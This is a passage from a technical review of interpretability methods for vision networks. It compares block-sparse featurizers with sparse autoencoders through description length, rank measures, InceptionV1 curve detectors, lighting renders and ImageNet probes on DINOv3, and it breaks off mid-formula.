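An R² of 0.8 allows very coarse rounding. If the entries follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, it corresponds to a rounding step of about 1.55, which turns more than half of them into zeros. A linear readout still works because it sums hundreds of entries, so the rounding errors mostly cancel. A featurizer's errors can do more harm, because missing a rare concept altogether barely changes R² but makes any task that relies on the concept fail. The two thresholds are therefore a better guide to how much noise the tasks tolerate than to how much a featurizer can safely leave out.

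### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging an SAE by how briefly it describes activations. Imagine a sender who transmits the active atoms and their weights to a receiver, who already has the decoder and uses it to rebuild each activation to within a fixed tolerance. The number of bits sent is the description length. With m active atoms out of n, and B bits for each weight, it is at most about

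m(B + log₂ n).

An SAE for the language model GPT-2 with 65 active atoms out of 25,000, and 7 bits per weight, needs 1,405 bits to describe the activation at each token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. Their own formula gives only about 2,006, which is 1,999 bits to identify the atom plus 7 for its weight. They seem to have multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it loses 7% of the variance while the other two lose nothing.

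Ayonrinde and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment on handwritten digits, which compared SAEs that reconstructed the digits equally well. SAEs with many active atoms learned small fragments, while those with very few learned shapes close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. The pictures are simple and the researchers judged the atoms by eye, but the result suggests that choosing the shortest description can favour reusable parts where sparsity alone would not.

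Fel and colleagues extended the criterion to blocks. Their description length has four terms:

- Naming the active blocks takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from G.
- Each coordinate of an active block costs ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where σ² is its variance and δ is the squared error allowed in each direction. With δ = 0.2, a block whose coordinates have variances 4, 2 and 1 costs 2.2 + 1.7 + 1.3 = 5.2 bits.
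- The residual is the part of the activation that the blocks do not reconstruct. Each of its 768 directions costs bits by the same formula, with the residual's variance in place of σ².
- The sender transmits the dictionary once, so its cost is spread over all the activations. For 32,768 three-dimensional blocks and 250 million patch tokens, it comes to about 4 bits per token.

Larger blocks shorten the residual but add coordinates to transmit, so the total can have a minimum at a moderate block size.

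Fel and colleagues consider the first term the most important. Specifying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If the blocks are three-dimensional, an SAE with the same number of directions has 12,288 atoms, and specifying which 24 are active takes about 247 bits. The SAE needs the extra 166 bits because any 24 atoms can be active together. But this calculation treats all combinations as equally likely. If the atoms were always active in the same groups of three, specifying the active groups would again take only about 81 bits.

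The paper's graphs instead vary b while keeping G and k fixed, so every point on a curve uses the same number of bits to name the active blocks. At G = 4,096 and k = 8, the SAE has 4,096 atoms with 8 active, while the three-dimensional BSF has three times as many directions and active coordinates. The curves therefore show whether extra coordinates per block justify the bits they add, but not whether grouping directions works better than an SAE with the same number of directions. The researchers trained the models needed to test this, such as a BSF with 4,096 four-dimensional blocks, 8 of them active, and an SAE with 16,384 atoms, 32 of them active.

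### Which block size gives the shortest description

The full experiment covered 288 configurations, 96 for each of the three variants, all trained on the last layer of DINOv3's base model. Block sizes ranged from 1 to 32, dictionary sizes from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64, though the largest combinations were left out. Fel and colleagues computed description lengths for permitted errors of 1, 5, 10 and 20% of the variance. The 10% and 20% levels match the accuracy that the depth and classification tasks required.

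At the 20% level, the Grassmannian variant, whose encoder reuses the decoder's directions, had its shortest descriptions at 2 to 4 dimensions. The best size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. The vanilla variant, which learns its encoder separately, did best at 1 to 3 dimensions. The group lasso variant could use the largest blocks, but its residual needed a longer description.

The vanilla result weakens the case against single directions, because in some settings the best block size was 1, which gives an SAE. It is also a fairer comparison than the Grassmannian result. A Grassmannian featurizer with b = 1 is an SAE that must detect each concept along the same direction it uses to reconstruct it, so it cannot correct for overlap between concepts. Some of the gain from larger Grassmannian blocks may come from this weak b = 1 baseline.

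The formula for the residual probably favours larger blocks too. In the standard theory of compression, a direction whose variance is no greater than δ needs no bits, because the sender can leave it out. The formula ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) assigns it half a bit when σ² equals δ. A residual with exactly the permitted error in all 768 directions would therefore take 384 bits instead of none, far more than the 81 bits for naming eight blocks. A featurizer can thus improve its score by shrinking the residual further than the tolerance requires. Fel and colleagues chose the formula to keep the best block size steady as δ changes. They could recompute the results with the standard formula without retraining anything.

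They consider the direction of the effect reliable, but not any single value of b, because the minima are shallow and they tried only a few block sizes.

### Three ways to count the dimensions in use

The best block size is a compromise for the whole dictionary. A particular block may use only some of its dimensions, and in the extreme case its contributions may all lie on one line. To measure this, one can take the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of a block's contributions along their principal directions and compute one of three statistics:

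- Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance, Σλᵢ/λ₁.
- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².
- Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλᵢ is each direction's share of the variance. *NeuroLens* (2026) uses the same formula for recordings of brain activity.

All three equal 1 if the contributions vary along one line, and b if they vary equally in every direction. Between these extremes they can differ widely:

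| Variances in the block | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| 7.5, then fifteen of 1 | 3 | 7.1 | 11.5 |

*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) explains that stable rank depends mainly on how much one direction dominates, while effective rank depends mainly on how many directions have a substantial share of the variance. In the last row, one direction has a third of the variance and the other fifteen share the rest equally. The stable rank is 3, the same as for a three-dimensional ball, even though the block uses all sixteen dimensions.

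Fel and colleagues' definition of stable rank is also ambiguous. Their main text applies the formula to a block's codes, which gives 1.75 for variances 4, 2 and 1. Their appendix applies the same formula to the covariance matrix, which squares each variance first and gives (16 + 4 + 1)/16, or 1.31.

The average stable rank in DINOv3 levelled off between 2 and 4, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. In their post about the work, Fel and colleagues say this is an average over 32,000 concepts and that 16-dimensional blocks rarely exceed a stable rank of 4. They conclude that most visual concepts in the model have two to four dimensions, but write, "We would not call this a final answer". The paper's largest dictionaries, with 32,768 blocks, had at most four dimensions per block. If the average came from one of these, it could not have exceeded 4 in any network.

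The effective rank of 16-dimensional blocks was about ten for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants (0.6 to 0.66 of the available dimensions) and less than three for the group lasso variant (about 0.17). The vanilla and Grassmannian blocks are therefore "roughly three-dimensional" only when measured by stable rank.

One argument for stable rank is that small variances may come from other concepts. A Grassmannian block also picks up parts of the other active concepts. As a rough estimate of this effect, suppose a concept is a single direction but occupies a 16-dimensional block, while 15 other blocks are active with contributions of equal length in random directions. Fel and colleagues scale activations to a squared length of about 768, so each contribution has a squared length of 48. Suppose a quarter of this, 12, comes from variation in the concept's strength, and the rest is constant and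 doesn't affect the covariance. The other concepts then add a variance of about 0.94 in every direction of the block.

The block's concept has only one dimension, but the block would have an effective rank of 8.2 and a stable rank of 2.1. Stable rank is more robust, but even a value of 2 is weak evidence that a concept in such a wide block needs more than one direction. Values of 3 or 4 are harder to explain this way. Real contributions don't have random directions or equal lengths, so a better check would measure the rank of blocks that recover straight segments in synthetic data.

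### Three dimensions of what?

All these statistics measure a concept's span, not its intrinsic dimension, so a circle and a filled disc both have rank 2. The curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) depends only on θ but varies equally in four dimensions, so its rank is 4. Fel and colleagues found a similar case in InceptionV1, where the representation traces a path through several planes as a single coordinate, the orientation of a curve in the image, changes.

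This casts doubt on their suggestion that concepts may have about three dimensions because pictures are projections of a three-dimensional world. A scene's three dimensions are coordinates, and a network can represent one coordinate in any number of dimensions. If concepts varied with three physical coordinates along curved surfaces, we would expect them to span more than three dimensions.

The measured number of dimensions also depends on the method. Two BSF variants trained on the same activations gave effective ranks of about ten and less than three. Fel and colleagues attribute the lower rank to the group lasso's shrinkage, which concentrates each block on a few directions. Dalili and Mahdavi deliberately favor fewer dimensions in their featurizer for language models by penalizing each group's nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to remove weak directions from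 the group. Strengthening this penalty would presumably produce lower-dimensional concepts from the same network.

Blocks may not match concepts one to one. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic tests, three unrelated segments could share a block, which would give it a rank of 3. Other concepts split across two blocks, so the rank of each block would underestimate the number of dimensions the concept spans. The average rank across blocks could therefore be close to three even if few concepts are three-dimensional. One could estimate how much the method itself contributes by training BSFs on random vectors with the same covariance as DINOv3's activations, since any preferred block size there would not come from concepts.

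The measurements also come only from the last layer of DINOv3, which was trained to make patch tokens useful for dense tasks such as depth estimation. Earlier layers may represent the same properties with a different span. Repeating the analysis on other layers and models would show how general the result is.

Retraining the featurizer from different random starting points would help distinguish the network's structure from structure introduced by the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) retrained ordinary SAEs from 96 starting points. Many atoms changed from run to run, but the subspace spanned by these unstable atoms was largely reproducible. Its effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions, however, and two random subspaces of that size overlap by about 60% by chance. The same test would be far more demanding for a single block, because two random three-dimensional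 subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap by only about 0.4%. If the same three-dimensional block kept appearing in independent runs, its subspace would almost certainly reflect the structure of DINOv3's activations.

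## A test case: the orientation of curves in InceptionV1

The orientation of a curve has a single known coordinate, the angle, which a researcher can set by drawing an arc and turning it through 360 degrees. This makes it easier to check than a concept in DINOv3, where nobody knows beforehand how many coordinates a concept has or what shape it should form. Researchers have described InceptionV1's response to rotated arcs in three ways: as a family of neurons, as the atoms of an SAE and as one block.

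### Ten neurons that divide up the circle

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al.) studies ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron is most active for curves of one orientation and becomes less active as the curve turns away from it. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on its activity.

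It is easy to misjudge what such a neuron detects. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379, for example, show clocks. The researchers therefore combined several tests. They adjusted the pixels of an image to make a neuron as active as possible, and always obtained curves, even when they also rewarded variety among the images. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the neuron's activity. When the pictures were weighted by that activity, clear and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total, but many of the remaining pictures turned out to contain faint curves he had missed.

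Two further tests used tuning curves, which plot a neuron's activity against one property of the image. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron, its activity fell along a bell-shaped curve while the activity of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. They also drew artificial arcs to vary orientation and radius separately. The best arcs raised a neuron's activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The neurons responded to arcs with a wide range of radii, but tiny changes to an arc could alter their activity by several standard deviations.

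According to *Zoom In*, a curve neuron in mixed3b responds this way because it has strong positive weights from simpler curve neurons of the same orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its curve neurons behaved much like those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, although InceptionV1 also has many smaller weights whose role is unknown.

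*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the family as ten rotated copies of one detector. If the copies were perfect, rotating the picture by 36 degrees would shift each neuron's activity to its neighbour. The ten activities would then change together with one angle. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) made this explicit by calling orientation a "tuning dimension" of the curve neurons. The idea that these neurons share a single coordinate therefore predates block-sparse featurizers.

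### Orientations without a neuron

The real neurons' preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Double curve detectors, which respond to two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps, but you can't tell from such a neuron's activity which of its two orientations is present.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers to look for the absent orientations. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, which contains most of the curve neurons, and gave the SAE eight times as many atoms as the branch has neurons. Most positions in an image produce little activity, so Gorton favoured positions with large activations when choosing the training data.

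When tested on artificial arcs, some atoms closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the neurons are tuned to. Curves at these orientations evidently produce a consistent pattern across several neurons, which an account based only on individual neurons misses.

The SAE also split a double curve detector into three main atoms, one for each of its orientations and one for both. Gorton suspected that the atom for both was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The maximum activation of that atom fell, and those of the other two rose. This fits the suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the network represents the two orientations as separate concepts, because a stronger penalty also favours atoms that point straight at common activations.

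The new atoms also do not establish how many curve detectors InceptionV1 has, because the number of atoms on a circle depends on the SAE's size and training. Gorton presents the work as an early report with examples, not a systematic survey.

### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian block-sparse featurizer on InceptionV1 with 16-dimensional blocks, far larger than a circle needs. They rotated artificial curves through 360 degrees and found one block that was active at every orientation, whereas each neuron or SAE atom was active only over a limited range.

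They then used Fourier analysis to study how the block's contribution m changes with the orientation θ. Any such closed path can be written as

m(θ) = c + Σ (u_ω cos ωθ + v_ω sin ωθ), summed over ω = 1, 2, 3, …,

where c is the average contribution, and u_ω and v_ω are fixed vectors. The term for each ω is called a harmonic. It lies in the plane of its two vectors and goes around that plane ω times while the curve in the picture turns once. In the block, the first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance around c.

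Turning a bowl-shaped arc by 180 degrees makes it an arch. The first and third harmonics change sign, but the second stays the same, because cos 2(θ + 180°) equals cos 2θ. The second harmonic therefore encodes the line along which the arc lies, but not which side it bulges toward. It changes sign when the arc turns by 90 degrees. The third harmonic repeats every 120 degrees.

θ determines all of these harmonics, so none of them adds a new coordinate, but they make similar orientations easier to tell apart. With the measured shares, a small turn of the curve moves the block's contribution about twice as far as it would on a plain circle with the same total variance.

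Enough harmonics can reproduce any response, including pure noise, so Fel and colleagues ran a control. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for the real response.

This rules out noise, which was never a likely explanation. The control used independent noise at each of 1,800 orientations, 0.2 degrees apart, which spreads the noise variance evenly over 900 harmonics. Noise made up about 34% of the variance in the control's output, so it contributed about 0.04% of the variance at each harmonic. Any response that changes smoothly as a curve turns will have far more variance than that in its first few harmonics.

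Fel and colleagues also point out that the path winds exactly ω times in the plane of harmonic ω. This follows from the definition of a harmonic, so it isn't separate evidence for a special structure. Clean loops suggest that the planes are nearly perpendicular, as they would be for a family of rotated detectors.

### Ordinary detectors produce harmonics too

Suppose ten neurons are evenly spaced around the circle, and a neuron with preferred orientation φ has the activity max(0, cos(θ − φ)). It is most active at φ and inactive more than 90 degrees away. The Fourier series of this tuning curve, with φ = 0, is

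max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2) cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

A term a cos ωθ has variance a²/2, so the first two harmonics have variances of 0.125 and 0.0225. The total variance is 1/4 − 1/π², or 0.149, so the first harmonic accounts for 84% of it and the second for 15%. The other neurons have shifted copies of the same curve, and shifting a curve doesn't change the size of its harmonics, so these shares also hold for all ten neurons together.

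A second harmonic thus appears even though each neuron has a single peak and nothing in the population is specially built to ignore a turn of 180 degrees. This tuning curve has no third harmonic, but narrower ones do. *Curve Detectors* describes the real curves as roughly Gaussian, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 degrees reproduces the network's measured response closely:

| Percentage of variance in each harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
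|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified-cosine detectors (calculated) | 84 | 15 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gaussian detectors, 20 degrees wide (calculated) | 43 | 30 | 16 | 7 |
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Contribution of the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control with noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The width of 20 degrees comes from fitting the measured shares, but it agrees with a separate observation. Before thresholding, neuron 379's activity is near zero for some curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, and a Gaussian of this width falls to 8% of its peak at that distance.

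A family of single-peaked detectors could produce harmonics of about the observed size. But the match doesn't prove that evenly spaced Gaussian neurons produce the whole response, because the real family has gaps and other neurons also respond to curves. The block has a larger first harmonic than the raw response because its encoder is a linear map, which can change the relative sizes of the harmonics. The block cannot create new harmonics while it stays active.

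Detectors can also explain why one block covers the whole circle. A block with 16 dimensions has room for the axes of all ten curve neurons. In the rectified-cosine example, these neurons form five opposite pairs, and only one neuron in each pair is active at a time. The squares of their activities always sum to 5/2, so a block containing their axes would have a length of 1.58 at every orientation, even though each neuron is active over only half the circle.

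### Do the neurons "read from" a manifold?

Fel and colleagues conclude that the curve detectors "actually read from a single continuous curve manifold". This is reasonable as a statement about shape, because as a curve rotates, the activities of the ten detectors trace a closed path in a ten-dimensional space, and each neuron's activity depends on the position along that path.

Either description can be calculated from the other. A discrete Fourier transform turns the ten activities into ten new numbers: the average activity, two coordinates for each of the first four harmonics, and one number for the fifth. The inverse transform recovers the ten activities exactly. In the idealised example, multiplying each activity by cos φ and adding the results gives exactly 2.5 cos θ, and using sin φ gives 2.5 sin θ, so the two sums trace a circle as θ varies. Taking the dot product of a point on this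 circle with a fixed direction, then setting negative values to zero, gives back a detector's activity.

The claim is harder to defend as a causal claim. A featurizer computes its blocks from the activities of a layer's neurons, so those neurons can't receive input from the blocks. They could receive input from a curve manifold in the previous layer, but showing this would require analyzing the weights between the layers.

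Fel and colleagues also call the large number of SAE atoms an artefact of the featurizer, not a property of the network. This is fair for the atoms but doesn't apply to the neurons, which exist without a featurizer and have their own weights to later layers.

The block's advantage is that the featurizer grouped the relevant directions automatically. Olah noticed the family of curve neurons by inspection in 2018, and an SAE does not group its atoms. A method that finds such families without labels would be useful in networks nobody has studied by hand, even if neurons and blocks describe the same activations.

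In their post about the work, Fel and colleagues also claim that some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees because these neurons respond to the second harmonic. Olah and colleagues explain such repetition more simply, by the symmetry of the feature itself. A straight line turned by 180 degrees is the same line, so a line detector has to respond equally to both. The response of any neuron with this symmetry can contain only even harmonics, whatever produces it, so the second harmonic describes the symmetry but doesn't explain how it arises.

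The curve neurons of mixed3b do not have this symmetry. Curve neurons in the two preceding layers also respond slightly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but these "echoes" have disappeared by mixed3b. The network seems to be getting better at distinguishing opposite curves at this stage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is preserving what they have in common.

### One coordinate in more than three dimensions

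The curve block is a measured example of a concept whose representation occupies more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to specify it. Orientation has intrinsic dimension 1. But if each harmonic spreads its variance evenly over its own plane, the largest variance in any direction is half of the strongest harmonic's 58.9%, or 29.5% of the total. The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by this largest variance, is then about 3.4.

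Other statistics give different values for the same path. The participation ratio is about 5, the effective rank is at least 6.5, and the stable rank is 2.3 by the formula in Fel and colleagues' appendix.

The rank depends on the width of the tuning curves, even though only one property of the picture varies in each case. It is 2.4 for rectified-cosine detectors and 4.6 for Gaussian detectors with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Halving the standard deviation to 10 degrees, with enough neurons to cover the circle, would raise the rank to 9.4.

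These paths also have a constant part, which a circle centred on the origin lacks. ReLU neurons never have negative activities, so their average is positive. In the rectified-cosine example, the constant part accounts for 41% of the squared length. It takes up one more dimension in a block, but covariance statistics exclude it.

### What would favour one description

The weights that connect the curve neurons to the next layer are more informative than more precise measurements of the activations, because both descriptions fit the activations. A researcher could order a later neuron's weights by the preferred orientations of the curve neurons and calculate the harmonics of these weights. If the preferred orientations are evenly spaced, each harmonic of the later neuron's input is, up to a constant, the product of the matching harmonics of the weights and the activations. If the weights follow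 a cosine, the later neuron receives only the first harmonic, however large the others are in the activations.

Olah and colleagues examined a similar circuit between two layers of curve neurons, using four orientations 90 degrees apart. The weights were positive between neurons of the same orientation and negative between opposite ones. If the weights at right angles were zero, every even harmonic, including the second, would cancel, because the later neuron would receive the difference between two opposite detectors. But the researchers chose these neurons for their clean weights, and four orientations can't separate the first harmonic from the third. The analysis would have to include the whole family of curve neurons and every position in the filters.

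One could also remove the second harmonic from the curve neurons' activities while the network runs. If this changed later neurons no more than removing equal variance along random directions in the same subspace, the second harmonic would probably be a by-product of the detectors' width. If later neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees responded much less, that would support the claim that they depend on the second harmonic.

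One could test the manifold as a whole by moving the curve neurons' activities along the path to an orientation between those that two neurons prefer, and comparing the effect with that of activating neurons in combinations that no single curve produces. Inputs from different neurons simply add in the next layer under either description, so the effects have to be compared in later layers. If later neurons responded normally only when the whole pattern matched a real curve, this would favour the manifold. If each curve neuron had much the same effect regardless of its neighbours' activity, separate detectors would be the better description.

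Pictures with several curves in one place would make a good test. A small, complete circle contains curves of every orientation, so it should activate the entire family. If the ten activities were equal, all their harmonics would cancel, and the activation would sit at the centre of the ring, where no angle is defined. The ten separate activities would still describe the picture directly. Olah and colleagues found that the network has circle detectors, which combine curve neurons of all orientations using weights that rotate from one neuron to the next.

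If later layers depend mainly on the ten detectors, they should respond more weakly to curves whose orientations fall in the gaps between those neurons. If they use the continuous pattern that Gorton's atoms and the block recovered, they should respond about as strongly there as elsewhere. An experimenter could measure the responses to artificial arcs, then remove the contributions of the ten neurons and of the remaining neurons in turn to see which group the responses depend on.

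## Checking recovered concepts against labels and controlled lighting

Experimenters can easily control the orientation of an arc, but they can't change most properties of a realistic picture, such as a rabbit's furriness, by a known amount. Lighting is an exception, because rendering software can move the sun and leave everything else in place. Fel and colleagues used controlled lighting to check a block-sparse featurizer that they had trained on DINOv3 without labels. They also compared its blocks with the class labels of ImageNet photographs.

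### Moving the sun

A photograph doesn't record how much sunlight reached an object, because brightness in the image depends on the light, the share of it that the surface reflects and the camera's exposure. Lighting also varies with the subject, since a low sun is more common in pictures of beaches than of kitchens. A renderer computes the picture from a description of the scene, so the experimenter knows where the sun is, can calculate how much light falls on each surface, and can make two pictures that differ only in the sun.

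Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, in the program Blender. They moved the sun around each model (its azimuth) and raised it from 15 to 90 degrees above the horizon (its elevation). They then ranked the BSF's blocks by how closely their contributions varied with the lighting across the whole series.

Of the two blocks that stood out, one follows luminance, which the researchers describe as the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and the other follows the amount of cast shadow in the picture. Both were active on all twelve models. At every elevation, the length of the luminance block's code rose and fell with the true luminance as the sun moved around.

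Direct sunlight produces a fairly specific pattern to match. A matt surface receives light in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the sun's direction and the surface's perpendicular. An upright wall therefore receives cos e cos a, where e is the sun's elevation and a is its azimuth measured from the direction the wall faces, or no direct light if this product is negative. As the sun circles at an elevation of 15 degrees, the light on the wall varies between 0 and 0.97. At 60 degrees it never exceeds 0.5, and with the sun overhead the azimuth makes no difference. A flat roof receives sin e whatever the azimuth. A block that responded only to the object's shape would stay constant as the sun moved.

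Varying the azimuth also helps separate light from shadow. On level ground, an object's shadow is 3.7 times its height when the sun is 15 degrees above the horizon, equal to its height at 45 degrees, and almost gone at 90. Upward-facing surfaces receive more light as the sun rises, so if only the elevation changed, a shadow detector could look like a light detector with its sign reversed.

### How much the lighting blocks show

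The two blocks fit well partly because the researchers chose them for their fit. If we compared 32,768 unrelated responses, one for each block in the largest dictionaries, with ten independent measurements, we would expect about one to have a correlation above 0.95 or below -0.95. With a hundred measurements, we would expect about one to have a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4. There are fewer independent measurements than pictures, because a small movement of the sun hardly changes the picture.

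The ranking already favored blocks that behaved consistently across the series, so the consistency of the top-ranked blocks is not a separate finding, though coincidence alone is still unlikely across twelve objects and several elevations. Ranking the blocks on six objects and testing the top-ranked ones on the other six would give an unbiased estimate of the fit, but Fel and colleagues report no such split.

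A more serious alternative is that the luminance block measures how bright the patches look rather than how much light falls on them. Brightness and illumination rise and fall together when only the sun moves, but not necessarily when the surfaces differ. A white object that reflects 80% of the light and a grey one that reflects 40% look equally bright if the grey one receives twice as much light. If the block's length were the same for both, it would be measuring brightness, which is a much simpler property of an image than illumination. Blender could easily render images of such pairs.

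The experiment also provides little evidence that blocks are better than single directions. Fel and colleagues write that an SAE would split the lighting into many directions, "one per region and intensity", but they don't report the same search over an SAE's atoms. That search could well find atoms that follow the lighting, since *Into the Rabbit Hull* had already found SAE atoms in DINOv2 that respond to lighting or shadows. A fair comparison would rank an SAE's atoms on the same renders and report how well the best one follows the luminance curve.

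The researchers measured the block's length, which is a single number that a single direction could also represent. They add that position within the block orders the degree of illumination, but the length already shows this. The block would need its extra dimensions if they held something else about the light, such as whether it comes from the left or the right. One could test this by checking whether two sun positions that give equal luminance from opposite sides occupy different places in the block.

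### The best single concept for each class

Labels allow a broader check, over many concepts at once. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues looked for the one block that best detected it:

1. They took the patches on which a block was active and labelled each with the class of its picture.
2. They used logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to find the direction v within the block that best separated the class from the rest.
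3. They scored a picture by the largest value along v among its 196 patches.
4. They set the threshold that gave the highest F1, and kept the block with the best result.

For example, a detector that finds 40 of a class's 50 pictures and raises 10 false alarms has an F1 of 2 × 40/(2 × 40 + 10 + 10), or 0.8. The researchers treated an SAE the same way, except that an atom has only one direction, so there was nothing to fit in step 2. The blocks had a higher F1 than the atoms at every number of active blocks, and the difference grew with block size.

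Step 2 gives a block much more freedom than an atom. An SAE would need at least 34 atoms in three dimensions, and 114 in four, to have one within 20 degrees of every direction. Using the labels to pick the best direction in a block is therefore like using them to pick the best of dozens of candidate atoms. This alone would favour blocks, especially larger ones.

One block in DINOv3 covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, which are separate ImageNet classes. When Fel and colleagues generated images to match points along a path through this block, the images changed smoothly from leaves to florets. If a detector responded equally to every picture of either vegetable and to nothing else, its F1 for cauliflower would be only 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of each. A direction within the block that points from leaves to florets could score close to 1.

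In this example, position within the block is informative about cauliflower, although the block as a whole is not selective for it. The F1 results are good evidence that positions within blocks carry information about classes, but weaker evidence for the researchers' interpretation that blocks carry "finer, more class-selective concepts" than single directions do. One could test that interpretation by scoring each block by its length alone, or by giving the SAE a small group of atoms and fitting a direction to them using the same labels.

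As in the description-length curves, blocks also get more coordinates for the same number of active units. With 64 units active, a four-dimensional BSF has 256 coordinates per patch, while the SAE has 64. The labels apply to whole pictures, so a high F1 doesn't show that the concept is active on the object. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" atoms, which are active everywhere except on the object, could also detect its class.

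A comparison with random directions shows how much of a match with labels comes from searching a large dictionary. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) makes this comparison for SAEs trained on all the layers of DINOv2, counting the features that capture superordinate concepts (broad categories that contain narrower ones). Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 scored above 0.99 on the paper's measure of coverage, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 features. About 80 times as many SAE features as random vectors reached this level, but they made up fewer than one in a thousand of the SAE features. Random blocks with fitted directions would be a similar control for the F1 test.

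### Smooth maps

Objects, shadows and surfaces usually cover several neighbouring patches, so a concept that tracks one of them should have a smooth map. Fel and colleagues made a 14 by 14 map for each concept in a picture, using the length of a block's code or the absolute weight of an SAE's atom. They kept the eight strongest concepts per picture and scaled each map so that its squared values summed to 1. They measured roughness by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between adjacent patches. With 64 active units, four-dimensional blocks had maps about five times smoother than those of single directions. The block maps were also smoother when the differences were squared before being added.

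A factor of five is a large difference in total variation. Suppose a concept is active on 25 patches, each with the value 0.2 and none at the edge of the picture. If no two of the patches touch, each differs by 0.2 from its four neighbours, so the total variation is 25 × 4 × 0.2 = 20. If the same 25 patches form a square, only the 20 borders around its outside contribute, and the total is 20 × 0.2 = 4.

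Tiling could produce this difference. Along a rabbit's ear, the activation may pass from one atom's stretch of the concept to another's, which would make each atom's map patchy. The block's length can stay constant even as its coordinates change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Pooling unrelated atoms wouldn't have the same effect. If two concepts are each active on 25 isolated patches and none of the 50 touch, the total variation of the combined map is about 28, higher than for either map alone.

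But a concept can have low total variation without being well localised, since a block that is equally active on every patch scores 0. Several of the eight strongest concepts in a picture may cover most of it, and concepts from larger blocks may be more likely to do this because those blocks capture more of each activation. DINOv3's activations are also smooth to begin with, partly because of its training. Comparing only maps that cover similar areas, and including blocks with random directions, would show how much of the fivefold difference comes from the learned concepts.

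### Reading tasks from the codes

A featurizer can produce tidy concepts but leave out information that a task needs. To test for this, Fel and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, on the codes of BSFs and SAEs. They compared these with probes trained on DINOv3's activations. The probes trained on codes were better at classifying ImageNet pictures. They came close to the probes trained on activations, but did not surpass them, at segmenting ADE20K scenes and estimating depth in NYUv2. Results on all three tasks improved as more blocks were active.

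Probes on the codes fall short on segmentation and depth even though they have tens of thousands of inputs instead of 768. A BSF rebuilds an activation as x̂ = zD, so a linear probe with weights w on the rebuilt activation computes zDw, which is also a weighted sum of the entries of the code z. The best linear probe on the code can therefore match any linear probe on the rebuilt activation. If it still does worse than a probe on the original activation, the code has probably lost information that the task uses, though difficulty training such a large probe could also contribute.

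The featurizer computes the code from the activation, so the gain in classification doesn't come from added information. Selecting the largest blocks is a nonlinear step, which can make existing information easier for a linear probe to use. The researchers also summarised each picture by the largest absolute value of each code entry across its patches, so a concept that appears on a single patch can influence the result, whereas averaging would dilute it.

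*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports that ordinary SAE codes, which don't use blocks, also beat the original embeddings at classifying pictures that differ from the training data, with little difference between SAE designs. Sparse codes seem to help classification whether their units are single directions or subspaces.

### One network or many?

All these checks on blocks used a single network, DINOv3, so a luminance block could reflect something that most image networks learn or a peculiarity of this one. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied a related question in 162 networks with diverse designs and training objectives.

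They showed every network the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took one vector per picture from the layer before the output. Vectors from different networks have different lengths and axes, so the researchers compared similarities between pictures instead. For pictures i and j, the similarity is

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)),

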